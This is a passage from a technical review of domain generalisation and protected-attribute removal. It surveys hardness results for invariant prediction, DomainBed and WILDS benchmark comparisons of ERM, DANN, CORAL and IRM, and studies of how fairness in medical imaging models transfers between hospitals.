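The one-dimensional example shows how little this leaves. Suppose a developer has labels for both of its domains and finds the good encoder, which reflects the second. Inputs in a new domain lie between 3 and 4. Nothing in training determines where the encoder sends them. It might place them correctly, reverse them or map them outside the range of R on which the head was trained. Real encoders vary more smoothly than this, and developers hope that an encoder which removes three hospitals' staining styles will also remove a fourth's. That is an assumption about networks and hospitals, and invariance across the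 first three doesn't imply it. (Benchmarks have tested it extensively.)

Even an encoder that finds the right invariant feature may not be the most accurate choice. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) consider photographs of cows and camels in which the background matches the animal 95% of the time in one training domain and 70% in another. An invariant model ignores the background because its reliability varies between domains. This protects the model if the correlation reverses, but a model that also uses the background could be more accurate in any new domain where backgrounds match the animal more than half the time.

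### When the invariant features are hard to find

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a small number of training domains may not contain enough information to identify the stable features. Newer results cover cases where the domains contain enough information, but using it takes too long.

Gu and colleagues study linear prediction in two domains. Their algorithm receives the exact covariances of all the variables, as if it had unlimited data. It must determine whether some set of features has the same nonzero best linear predictor in both domains. For example, let Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise, and let X₃ be an effect of Y that is stronger in one domain. The set {X₁, X₂} meets this condition, but no set containing X₃ does.

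Checking one set of features is easy, but 30 features have about a billion subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it (one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the number of features) would imply polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but this is the unproven conjecture P ≠ NP. The problem stays hard even when the data identify the invariant predictor. Ordinary regression on the same covariances is easy, so the difficulty comes from requiring invariance.

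*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for algorithms that learn from samples. The paper constructs data in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few features, and adds a spurious feature whose link to the label differs between domains. An exhaustive search can find the hidden combination from a reasonable number of samples, but it takes exponential time. If the paper's main assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a good approximation from the same samples.

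Zhou and colleagues assume that there is a problem where samples are easy to generate and one sparse combination of features predicts the label, and where exhaustive search can find that combination from polynomially many samples but no polynomial-time algorithm can. Work on the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, makes this assumption plausible. However, they say they do not derive it from the presumed hardness of planted clique, so their result is more conditional than that of Gu and colleagues.

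The theorem also has less to do with removing spurious features than the paper's title suggests. In the construction, the spurious feature is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between domains. Finding the combination that predicts the label is hard, but it would be just as hard with one domain and no spurious feature. The theorem shows that an identifiable invariant predictor can be impractical to find, but the result of Gu and colleagues is stronger evidence that invariance itself is the obstacle.

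Both results describe worst cases. Zhou and colleagues list structures that make the problem manageable, such as when the spurious features' correlation with the label changes visibly between domains and the stable features' correlation does not. They also find that how much the domains differ matters more than how many there are. In one of their models, halving the separation between domains quadruples the data required, and with no separation, no amount of data is enough.

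Their experiments are consistent with this account but provide little evidence about deep networks. On synthetic data, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method. On a version of Colored MNIST, evidently with less label noise than the original, they compared a network trained on greyscale images with three methods that were given the colour images.

| Training images | Greyscale | Adversary on colour | Invariant risk minimisation | ERM |
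|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 74.5% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

With four times as much data, the adversarial method's gap to the greyscale network shrank from 7.5 points to 1.5. The problem here was mostly too few examples, and ordinary training also improved with more. Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring how much the training domains differ before blaming the algorithm, and collecting more varied domains if they differ too little.

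## What do benchmarks show about accuracy in unseen domains?

Papers that introduce a method for domain generalisation usually report that it beats ERM. Until 2020, however, researchers used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, any of which could have produced the gains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, introduced DomainBed, software that trains and tunes every method under the same conditions, and found that none was clearly better than ERM.

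### DomainBed

The published study covers 14 methods and seven image datasets. Two contain coloured or rotated digits. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in different places. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the domains are styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left out each domain in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the one left out.

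Each method has hyperparameters, settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the adversary's weight λ. The researchers tried 20 random combinations for each method and hidden domain and ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks. The table shows average accuracy across the seven datasets under three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. Conditional DANN hides the domain among examples with the same label, and CORAL matches the means and covariances of the domains' representations.

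| Data used to choose hyperparameters | ERM | DANN | Conditional DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 66.6% | 66.1% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.2% | 63.4% | 62.2% | 65.0% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.7% | 67.7% | 68.2% | 69.2% |

Under the first rule, ERM scored slightly higher than both adversarial methods and 0.9 points below CORAL, the best of the 14. Under the second, CORAL led ERM by 1.8 points, so the paper's statement that no method beats ERM by more than one point holds only for the first and third rules. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level.

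ERM did well partly because this version was stronger than the baselines in earlier papers. A larger network raised its average accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead. On four datasets with published results, ERM averaged 81.9%, compared with 81.6% for the best earlier method on each dataset.

The tie with ERM is also weaker evidence against these methods than it seems. Many of them turn into ERM when their penalty weight is near zero, so equal scores may mean that tuning chose a weak penalty. An earlier version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also notes that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domains change how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels. If no correlation reverses in the new domain, an invariant model has less of an advantage.

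### Why the tuning rule matters

Developers can't choose the penalty weight λ by minimising the training loss, because a penalty usually makes the training data harder to fit. They have to compare trained models on validation data, and in domain generalisation none of that data comes from the test domain.

On Colored MNIST, choosing λ, the weight on the invariance term, by validation accuracy in the training domains can make a good method perform badly. Colour predicts the label for 85% of the validation images pooled from these domains, while digit shape predicts it for only 75%. The model with the highest validation accuracy therefore tends to be one whose λ is so small that it still relies on colour.

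DomainBed averages accuracy on Colored MNIST over three test domains, each held out of training in turn. With tuning on the training domains, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) scored 52.0% and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) 51.5%. With tuning on the test domain, IRM scored 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. IRM can therefore look useless or quite good depending on which domains are used for tuning. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) did no better than ERM even when tuned on the test domain (57.0%), which is unsurprising because removing domain information from the features does not remove colour here.

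ERM's score on this dataset fell to 36.7% when models were chosen by holding out one training domain at a time, even though this seems like better practice for an unseen domain. That score is the average of 50%, 50% and 10%, which suggests that the chosen models did no better than chance in two of the three domains. This is probably because colour predicts opposite labels in two of the domains. If those two are the training domains, a model trained on one learns the colour rule and does worse than chance on the other, so a model that has learned nothing gets a higher validation score and is chosen instead.

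The rule for choosing hyperparameters also affects accuracy beyond toy data. On Terra Incognita, changing the rule moved ERM's accuracy between 41.4% and 53.0%, a wider range than the 42.2% to 48.6% spanned by all 14 methods when tuned on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. They reject tuning on the test domain as a way to compare methods because a developer could not do it in practice.

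Koh and colleagues tune models for WILDS, their collection of real-world datasets, on validation domains that differ from both the training and test domains, such as a fourth hospital for Camelyon17. This worked at least as well as tuning on the training domains, the reverse of DomainBed's result. They suggest that the results could differ because WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains, while DomainBed's domains are few and very unlike each other.

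Validation data can also mislead because some groups are tiny. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested corrections for spurious features, sometimes with only two validation examples from a minority group. With four groups, getting one of those two examples right or wrong changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, so a long search can find a model that gets both right by luck. Validation scores were consistently too high. In one experiment on photographs of celebrities, they led the researchers to choose a setting that generalised worse than another they had tried.

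### WILDS, with and without unlabelled data

On Camelyon17, an ERM model was 93.2% accurate on new tissue patches from its training hospitals but 70.3% accurate on patches from the test hospital. Koh and colleagues got 59.5% at the test hospital with CORAL and 64.2% with IRM. The standard deviations across runs were 6 to 8 points. CORAL did worse than ERM on seven of the nine WILDS datasets where they tried it. Its one large gain was in detecting toxic comments, which they attribute to their implementation because it also sampled rare groups more often.

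DANN and CORAL were designed for domain adaptation, where the developer has unlabelled data from the target domain. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, therefore added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. The table shows the six on which they tested both methods. Higher is better in every row. F1 and average precision both measure how well a model finds the true cases without raising false alarms.

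| Task | What is new in the test data | Score | ERM | DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital | Accuracy | 82.0% | 68.4% | 77.9% |
| Land use from satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 34.8% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Animal species | Camera location | F1, averaged over species | 32.2 | 31.9 | 27.9 |
| Star rating of a review | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
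| Wealth from satellite images | Country | Correlation with true wealth, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Biological activity of a molecule | Molecular structure | Average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 | 26.6 |

DANN scored below ERM on all six datasets, though the gap was less than one point on three of them. The unlabelled data came from the test domains for every dataset except the animal pictures, where it came from other cameras.

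A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain these results, because the same code for DANN beat ERM on a standard test of adapting from photographs to sketches, although the code for CORAL did not. Sagawa and colleagues point out that domain adaptation benchmarks had mostly used shifts between photographs and drawings, real and synthetic images, or sets of digits. Success on these benchmarks evidently did not carry over to shifts between hospitals or countries.

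Simpler changes helped more on Camelyon17. ERM scored 82.0% when its training included randomly altered copies of the images, with colour changes that resemble differences in staining. It scored 70.8% without these copies.

### Where the errors come from

These benchmarks measure how often a method fails but not why. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022), divide a model's error in unseen domains into four parts. To do this, they measure four error rates:

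1. The model's error in its training domains.
2. The lowest error in the unseen domains that any head could achieve on the model's representation R.
3. The error in the unseen domains of the single head that does best on all domains together.
4. The model's actual error in the unseen domains.

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 2% on the training domains and 30% on the unseen domains. The first 2 points are training underfitting. If a new head trained on labels from the unseen domains still has 10% error there, the next 8 points are due to inseparable test representations. If a single head trained to work in all the domains has 15% error on the unseen ones, another 5 points come from misalignment between the training and test domains. The last 15 points come from a non-invariant classifier, because a better shared head exists but training did not find it.

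The table outlines an extreme case of each failure. R is a single number, and the head predicts 1 when R is above a cutoff.

| Failure | R for labels 0 and 1 in training domains | R for labels 0 and 1 in the unseen domain | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training underfitting | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | The encoder has discarded the label everywhere |
| Inseparable test representations | −1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | No head can separate the unseen examples |
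| Training–test misalignment | −1 and 1 | 1 and −1 | Each domain needs a different head |
| Non-invariant classifier | −1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | A cutoff of 0.75 works everywhere, but training puts it at 0 |

Galstyan and colleagues measured invariance with an attacker that predicts the domain from the representation R, first among the training domains and then with an unseen domain included. They proved that a model with no training errors also makes no errors in unseen domains if, within each class, R has the same distribution across the training and unseen domains. But an algorithm can enforce this condition only in the domains it trains on.

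Their first experiment shows how much that matters. They made a version of Colored MNIST with three digits and five domains, in which each digit has its own colour in each domain. Colour therefore identifies the digit perfectly within a domain, but the colours change from one domain to the next. (Each "colour" is a list of 50 numbers, so the images have 50 channels instead of three.)

All the methods, including ERM, produced representations that were invariant across the training domains, but the attacker could recognise the unseen domain. Most models misclassified more than 80% of its images, which is worse than guessing among three digits. R still contained the digit information, because a new head could separate the digits within the unseen domain almost perfectly. The failures were therefore due to misalignment and non-invariant classifiers.

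The exception was a penalty based on HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, which worked well only at the right strength. At a strength of about 1, it made R invariant across all the domains and reduced the error to 9%, the same as in training. Stronger penalties made the representations collapse, and at a strength of 0.1 the error stayed above 70%.

### Camelyon17 and frozen features

On Camelyon17, by contrast, Galstyan and colleagues found that invariance was almost the same for every method and did not correlate with error at the unseen hospitals. The dataset's classes are balanced, so label shift can't explain the errors. In models that performed well, the largest part of the error came from inseparable representations.

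Early in training, the attacker could easily distinguish the hospitals, and most of the error at the test hospital came from the classifier. As training continued, the hospitals became harder to distinguish, and the encoder became worse at separating tumour from normal tissue at the unseen hospitals, by an amount that varied widely between runs. This happened even with ERM, which has no invariance penalty.

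Galstyan and colleagues therefore froze the encoder of a network trained without labels on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained only a linear head on the tissue patches. The hospitals were easy to distinguish in the frozen representation.

| Model | Error at validation hospital | Error at test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network trained from random weights | 16.4% | 28.7% |
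| ERM on frozen features | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| ERM on frozen features, no penalty on large weights | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| IRM on frozen features | 14.7% | 8.1% |

A model can evidently do well at an unseen hospital without an invariant representation. But the experiment doesn't show that invariance caused the first model's errors. That model also had no pretraining and used a different architecture, so freezing was only one of three differences. Galstyan and colleagues say that the causal link between invariance and poor representations is unclear. The comparison also leaves out DANN and the HSIC penalty, which work by changing the encoder and so can't be applied to frozen features.

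Results from the extended WILDS benchmark suggest that pretraining is important. Sagawa and colleagues pretrained a network on unlabelled tissue patches, then trained all of it on labelled ones, freezing nothing. Its error at the test hospital was 8.6%. However, the unlabelled patches came from the test hospital itself, which gave this network an advantage the frozen one lacked.

The results for the two hospitals in the table also show the tuning problem. The model trained from random weights did better at the validation hospital, while the frozen models did better at the test hospital. On Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy at the two hospitals during training. On their Colored MNIST, the correlation between validation and test domains was 0.98 with the HSIC penalty but only 0.31 with DANN, so DANN would be much harder to tune.

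### Pretrained models and doubts about the benchmarks

Much of the field has since turned to pretrained models. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of an image, reports that older methods tried to extract features from the source data that would generalise, while newer ones start with a foundation model (a large network pretrained on very broad data) and try to preserve what it has already learned.

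*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that forcing a pretrained model's representation to be the same in every domain, as an invariance penalty tries to do, could make the model forget useful features. It recommends that the model keep information about the domain but separate it from the features used for classification.

Pretraining also makes the benchmarks harder to interpret, because the "unseen" domain may have been in the pretraining data. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions from the internet, is good at recognising objects in sketches and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) filtered such pictures out of a large web collection and trained CLIP on the 57 million natural images that remained. This version did significantly worse on sketches and paintings, which means much of the original's success came from having seen similar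 pictures.

DomainBed has a milder form of this problem because its networks start from weights trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from weights learned without labels and testing each trained model on several unseen domains instead of one. With a single test domain, researchers can more easily tune a method to that domain, even unintentionally.

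Foundation models still need training on some tasks. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) tested five of them without task-specific training. They did very well when the new domain differed in visual style. But on first-person videos of kitchen activities, the best was 39.7% accurate, compared with 59.8% for an ERM model trained on the source domains and 64.9% for a specialised method that used video and sound. The five foundation models were versions of CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, which are no longer current, so newer ones may do better.

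Recent results on DomainBed look much like the original ones. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares methods on a frozen pretrained encoder. ERM and IRM both averaged 62.2% on PACS and were within half a point of each other on VLCS and Office-Home. The paper's own method gained 2 to 4 points, but over a weak baseline, since ERM scored 85.5% on PACS in DomainBed, where it trained the whole network.

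### Where adversarial methods stand now

ERM is currently a safer default than adversarial training for unseen domains, and papers mostly use DANN as a baseline to beat. However, on VLCS, DANN beat ERM by 1.1 points when tuned on the training domains, and conditional DANN beat it by 2.3 points when tuned on the test domain. DANN has also repeatedly improved adaptation to unlabelled target data when the domains differ in style but contain the same classes in similar proportions, as with digits or with photographs and sketches.

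Hiding the domain works less well when the domains contain a spurious correlation. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested adaptation on Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and celebrity photographs, with very little unlabelled target data. Most existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. According to the paper, this is because methods such as DANN often align the spurious feature, for instance the background, instead of the one that determines the label.

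An adversary trained against the spurious feature itself has a better chance of beating ERM, as the colour adversary did on Colored MNIST. Zhou and colleagues expect methods that use information about the spurious feature to do best when that feature is simple and its link to the label changes greatly between domains, as in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. DomainBed's other shifts are mostly subtle and involve many features at once, which makes them harder to correct.

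Whether any method can beat ERM also depends on whether the spurious feature adds information that the other features lack. *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) calls a problem easy if it does not and hard if it does. For example, suppose severe illness leads both to long hospital stays and to readmission. If a model that predicts readmission is given the severity of the illness, the length of stay adds nothing, so ERM does not need it. Predicting how far a disease has spread is a hard problem, because coughing helps the prediction even when vaccination rates are known, but how common coughing is also depends on the season. ERM will use coughing, and its predictions may fail at another time of year.

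Even on a hard problem, accuracy in an unseen domain depends on which domains the developer has. In the usual Colored MNIST, the correlation between colour and label reverses only in the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests the effect of adding a fourth domain. When colour agrees with the label 70% of the time in the added domain, the standard methods still do far worse in the reversed domain than in the others. Most of that gap disappears when the agreement is only 20%, because the training data then include a domain in which relying on colour fails.

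## Does hiding protected attributes keep medical models fair at new hospitals?

Camelyon17 tests whether a model stays accurate at a new hospital. A medical model should also work equally well for different groups of patients, and a model that is fair where it was developed may not be fair elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both accuracy and fairness on chest X-rays from several countries.

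The study trained models on 70% of a Boston collection, about 250,000 chest images, and tested them on other images from that collection and on five other collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The four tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, and to recognise images with no abnormality. The protected attribute Z was age, race, sex, or sex and race combined. The study compared ERM with two methods that reweight the data to help some groups, one that averages the network's weights over training, and DANN and conditional DANN, which here hide the patient's group instead of the domain. With 12 hyperparameter settings and three random starts for each combination of task, attribute and method, this came to 3,456 models.

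To measure how much the representation R revealed about Z, the study froze each encoder and trained a logistic regression to predict Z from R. Logistic regression can find only linear information about Z. The fairness gap was the difference in how often the model missed disease between two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Equalised odds requires this gap to be zero.

### At the training hospital

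The ERM models encoded all four attributes, and their fairness gaps reached 30 percentage points for age. The age gap in detecting enlarged hearts was about 20 points. DANN and one of the reweighting methods closed that gap with a similar AUROC for detecting the disease. The other reweighting method, which resamples the data to balance the groups, narrowed gaps only in some cases. For models trained to predict 14 findings at once, DANN and conditional DANN both achieved fairness with little loss of AUROC.

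However, models with smaller fairness gaps on the "no abnormality" task tended to have larger gaps between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race.

### At other hospitals

Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. When the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. When the task was detecting collapsed lungs and the attribute was the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had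 a positive one below 0.5.

In one case, a model trained in California misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. When Yang and colleagues tested it in Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Their other main finding favours removal. When they used only Boston data to choose among models with a good AUROC there, picking the model that encoded the least about Z led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. They also took the model that was fairest in Boston from each training method, and DANN's had the smallest average gap elsewhere. Since DANN seldom beat ERM on the domain generalisation benchmarks, this is some of the best evidence that adversarial removal can help on new data. DANN's lead over conditional DANN is surprising, because conditional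 DANN aims more directly for equal error rates.

These averages cover 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute. Only one of the five outside collections recorded race, so 34 of the 42 concern age or sex alone. The p-values also overstate how certain the result is. The p-value for DANN against ERM is about 10⁻¹¹⁷, which is impossible for a rank-sum test on 42 cases per method, so the test must have treated the 1,000 random resamples of those cases as separate data.

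### Does encoding an attribute cause the gap?

Yang and colleagues also found that models which encoded Z more strongly had larger fairness gaps in Boston, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases they highlight. This doesn't show that removing Z would shrink the gaps. For example, a network that overfits might both encode more about age and make more errors on small groups, without one causing the other. The comparison of DANN with ERM is better evidence, because the researchers chose the training method. But adversarial training changes more than the encoding of Z, so it could have helped in some other way.

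An encoder can also store information that the classifier head doesn't use. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's fairness depends on an attribute it encodes. The researchers trained many versions of the same model and varied how much information about age each one encoded. They added a second head that predicted age, and multiplied its gradient by a different number in each version before passing it to the encoder. Positive numbers made the encoder store more about age, and negative ones reversed the gradient, as in DANN. If the model uses age as a shortcut, its fairness should change systematically with the amount of age information it encodes.

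They trained 125 models to detect fluid around the lungs, using 25 gradient scales and five random starts. They repeated this on two subsets of the data, one with a stronger link between age and disease and one with no link. The last column shows the correlation between an attacker's error in predicting age and the model's unfairness. A negative value means models that encoded less about age tended to be fairer.

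| Training data | Mean age difference, patients with and without fluid | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased subset | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced subset | About 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |

In the biased subset, gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness and slightly reduced AUROC. This is direct evidence that hiding a protected attribute can help when a model uses it as a shortcut.

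How strongly a model encoded age was a poor guide to its fairness across datasets. Brown and colleagues compared models from which an attacker could predict a patient's age to within about nine years. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the odds of a positive prediction changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for models trained on balanced data, and by 47% for those trained on biased data.

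Brown and colleagues found a shortcut involving race in a model that detected enlarged hearts, and some versions that encoded less about race were fairer with no loss of AUROC. A skin model that recognised acne less often in older patients also encoded age strongly, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on fairness. The correlation was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the test does not clearly separate these two cases. Brown and colleagues note that it detects shortcuts but does not measure how much harm they do.

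### When age is clinical information

For some diseases, age or sex is a legitimate part of the diagnosis. Suppose an X-ray sign appears in 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it, at any age. At one hospital, 40% of older patients and 5% of younger patients have the disease. Among patients with the sign, an older patient then has a 73% chance of having the disease and a younger patient has a 17% chance. If the hospital sees equal numbers of both groups, a model that can't use age gives everyone with the sign the same probability, 54%, which is too low for older patients and too high for younger ones.

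The table compares two models that diagnose the disease when its estimated probability exceeds 50%. The model that uses age diagnoses the disease in older patients who have the sign, but in no younger patients. The other model diagnoses it in everyone who has the sign. At a second hospital, which sees younger patients only by referral, 40% of each age group has the disease.

| Per 1,000 patients | Older, either hospital | Younger, first hospital | Younger, second hospital |
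|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 400 | 50 | 400 |
| Errors, model using age | 200 | 50 | 400 |
| Errors, model using only the sign | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Missed cases, model using age | 80 | 50 | 400 |
| Missed cases, model using only the sign | 80 | 10 | 80 |

At the first hospital, the model that uses age is more accurate overall (87.5% against 80%), although it misses every younger patient with the disease. At the second, its accuracy falls to 70%, and its use of age becomes a harmful shortcut. Whether an attribute is a shortcut therefore depends partly on which hospital uses the model and on how harmful a missed diagnosis is.

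The model that uses only the sign satisfies conditional invariance at both hospitals, because its error rates are the same for both age groups. It fails marginal invariance at the first hospital, where it diagnoses 44% of older patients and 23% of younger ones. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) proves that conditional invariance still holds when the disease becomes more or less common in each group, as long as patients from the same group with the same diagnosis look the same as before. Marginal invariance generally doesn't hold after such a change.

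Conditional invariance can still hide clinical information. If the disease tends to be more severe in older patients, making R independent of age among patients with the disease requires the encoder to give different severities the same representation.

### Why fairness fails to transfer

Hospitals usually differ in more than how common a disease is. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) give conditions under which a fixed model's fairness gaps stay the same at a new site. Its equalised-odds gap stays the same if P(X | Y, Z), the distribution of inputs among patients with the same diagnosis and group, is the same at both sites. Its demographic-parity gap stays the same if P(X | Z), the distribution of inputs within each group, is the same.

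Researchers tested a model that recognises skin conditions from photographs, trained on 12,024 cases from the United States. Its largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on American test cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. To find out what had changed, they drew a causal graph and compared each variable between the two countries, after reweighting the cases so that the variable's causes had the same distribution in both. The Colombian patients were older, and the frequency of some skin conditions differed between the countries even among patients of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed between the countries among patients with the same skin condition, age and sex. Neither requirement for fairness to transfer was met, so there was no reason to expect the model to stay fair.

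Correcting a model for fairness before moving it to a new setting can make it less fair there. Schrouff and colleagues trained another model on general intensive care patients to predict who would stay more than three days, then adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups. In the general units, this reduced the accuracy gap from about 7 points to 0.8. In cardiac units, which the model had not seen, the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16 after the adjustment, and the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points. The method changed the model's predictions but not its representation, so this is evidence about local fairness corrections in general, not adversarial removal in particular.

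### Controlled tests of removal

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that if the test data have the same distribution as the training data, removal can't be both effective (removing information about Z that ERM would have kept) and harmless (losing nothing from R that is useful for predicting Y). They argue that any information about Z that ERM keeps must help predict Y, so removing it must make prediction worse on data from the same distribution. This assumes that ERM keeps only useful information. Real encoders often keep more, as Ravichander and colleagues found with verb tense, so removal could sometimes be harmless in practice.

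Their experiments mostly agree with the theorem. They trained 660 models on X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, and tested adversarial removal with and without conditioning on the label. On data like the training data, removal without conditioning never clearly improved accuracy for either group. Yang and colleagues' finding of smaller gaps is compatible with this, because a gap can shrink without accuracy improving for anyone.

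Jones and colleagues then altered the training data for one group in three ways and tested on unaltered data. Marginal removal helped that group when they corrupted its images, provided that the images revealed Z clearly. It gave little benefit when they dropped some of the group's examples or changed its labels. When the images revealed Z only weakly, removal substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the features that predicted Z also predicted disease. It therefore matters to know how the training data are biased before choosing removal, but these experiments used artificial changes and did not test moves between real hospitals.

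Parikh and colleagues compared marginal and conditional removal more directly, on two X-ray tasks and five tabular datasets about people. They made the label less common in one group by discarding half of that group's positive examples. The table shows AUROC and then the equalised-odds gap in percentage points, with sex as Z.

| Task | ERM | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
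| Fluid in the lungs | 0.84, 10 | 0.83, 5 | 0.83, 2 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.85, 9 | 0.84, 5 | 0.84, 1 |
| High-level occupation (Dutch census) | 0.90, 5 | 0.71, 31 | 0.89, 3 |

On the census data, where the label applied to about 20% of women and 62% of men, marginal removal greatly increased the gap and reduced AUROC. On the X-rays it halved the gap, although an attacker could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the benefits in earlier studies came from incomplete removal, which may have acted as a mild regulariser. Conditional removal did better on all three tasks. However, both kinds of removal worsened calibration on the X-rays, and none of these tests involved a new hospital.

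Erasing the protected attribute Z from a finished representation gives cleaner evidence because the encoder stays the same. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports that erasing linear information about demographics from the features of three frozen image models reduced age-related gaps in missed diagnoses. This supports the view that some of the encoded information contributes to unfairness, at least for age.

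Changing the decision threshold may do more to reduce some gaps than changing the representation. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) reports tests of 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. None had a significant difference in AUROC between racial groups at either hospital. But at one hospital, 107 of the models had significantly different false positive rates, with a median difference of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding. At the other, 54 models did, with a median difference of 6. In the age example, the model that uses age already gives younger patients with the sign a higher probability than those without it. Without retraining the model, lowering the threshold for younger patients from 50% to 15% would find 40 of the 50 cases at the first hospital, but would also cause 190 false alarms.

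Other ways of retraining may also work better than hiding protected attributes. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compared ways to reduce bias, including adversarial training and reweighting, on X-rays from California and Boston. Retraining a tree-based classifier on a neural network's features, with active learning used to choose the training examples, reduced bias the most, both on data like the training data and on data from the other hospital.

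## What are the alternatives to removing the feature, and do they do better?

A classifier can stop relying on Z even if its representation R still contains it. Developers can edit the training examples so that Z no longer helps, train the model to do well on its worst group, or retrain only the classifier head on balanced data. Worst-group training and head retraining have raised worst-group accuracy well above ERM's on several benchmarks, while the results of editing depend heavily on which edits developers make.

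### Edited pairs

An edited pair consists of a training example X and a version X′ in which Z is different and everything else is the same. If X is a photograph of a duck on a lake, X′ might show the same duck in a forest. The developer can train on both with the same label, or add a penalty for predicting differently:

minimise L_Y + λ E[(p(X) − p(X′))²],

where p is the probability that the model assigns to label 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

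If X′ is what the input would have been with the other value of Z, the penalty is zero exactly when the model's predictions on these pairs are counterfactually invariant. An adversary doesn't detect the earlier XOR predictor's dependence on Z because the flips cancel out, but the predictor gets the largest possible penalty on every pair. The developer also doesn't have to choose between marginal and conditional invariance.

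Training on edited examples doesn't require labels for Z across the whole dataset, but the edits must be as exact as those in a perturbation test. Even if the model becomes invariant on the edited examples, it may not be on new ones.

### Human edits

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make the opposite kind of edit, changing the label and keeping the rest. A worker might turn a negative review of a horror film into a positive one. The word "horror" stays, so it appears once with each label and no longer predicts sentiment. This breaks the correlation between the label and everything the workers leave alone, including features nobody has identified as spurious, but it doesn't penalise a model for responding to Z.

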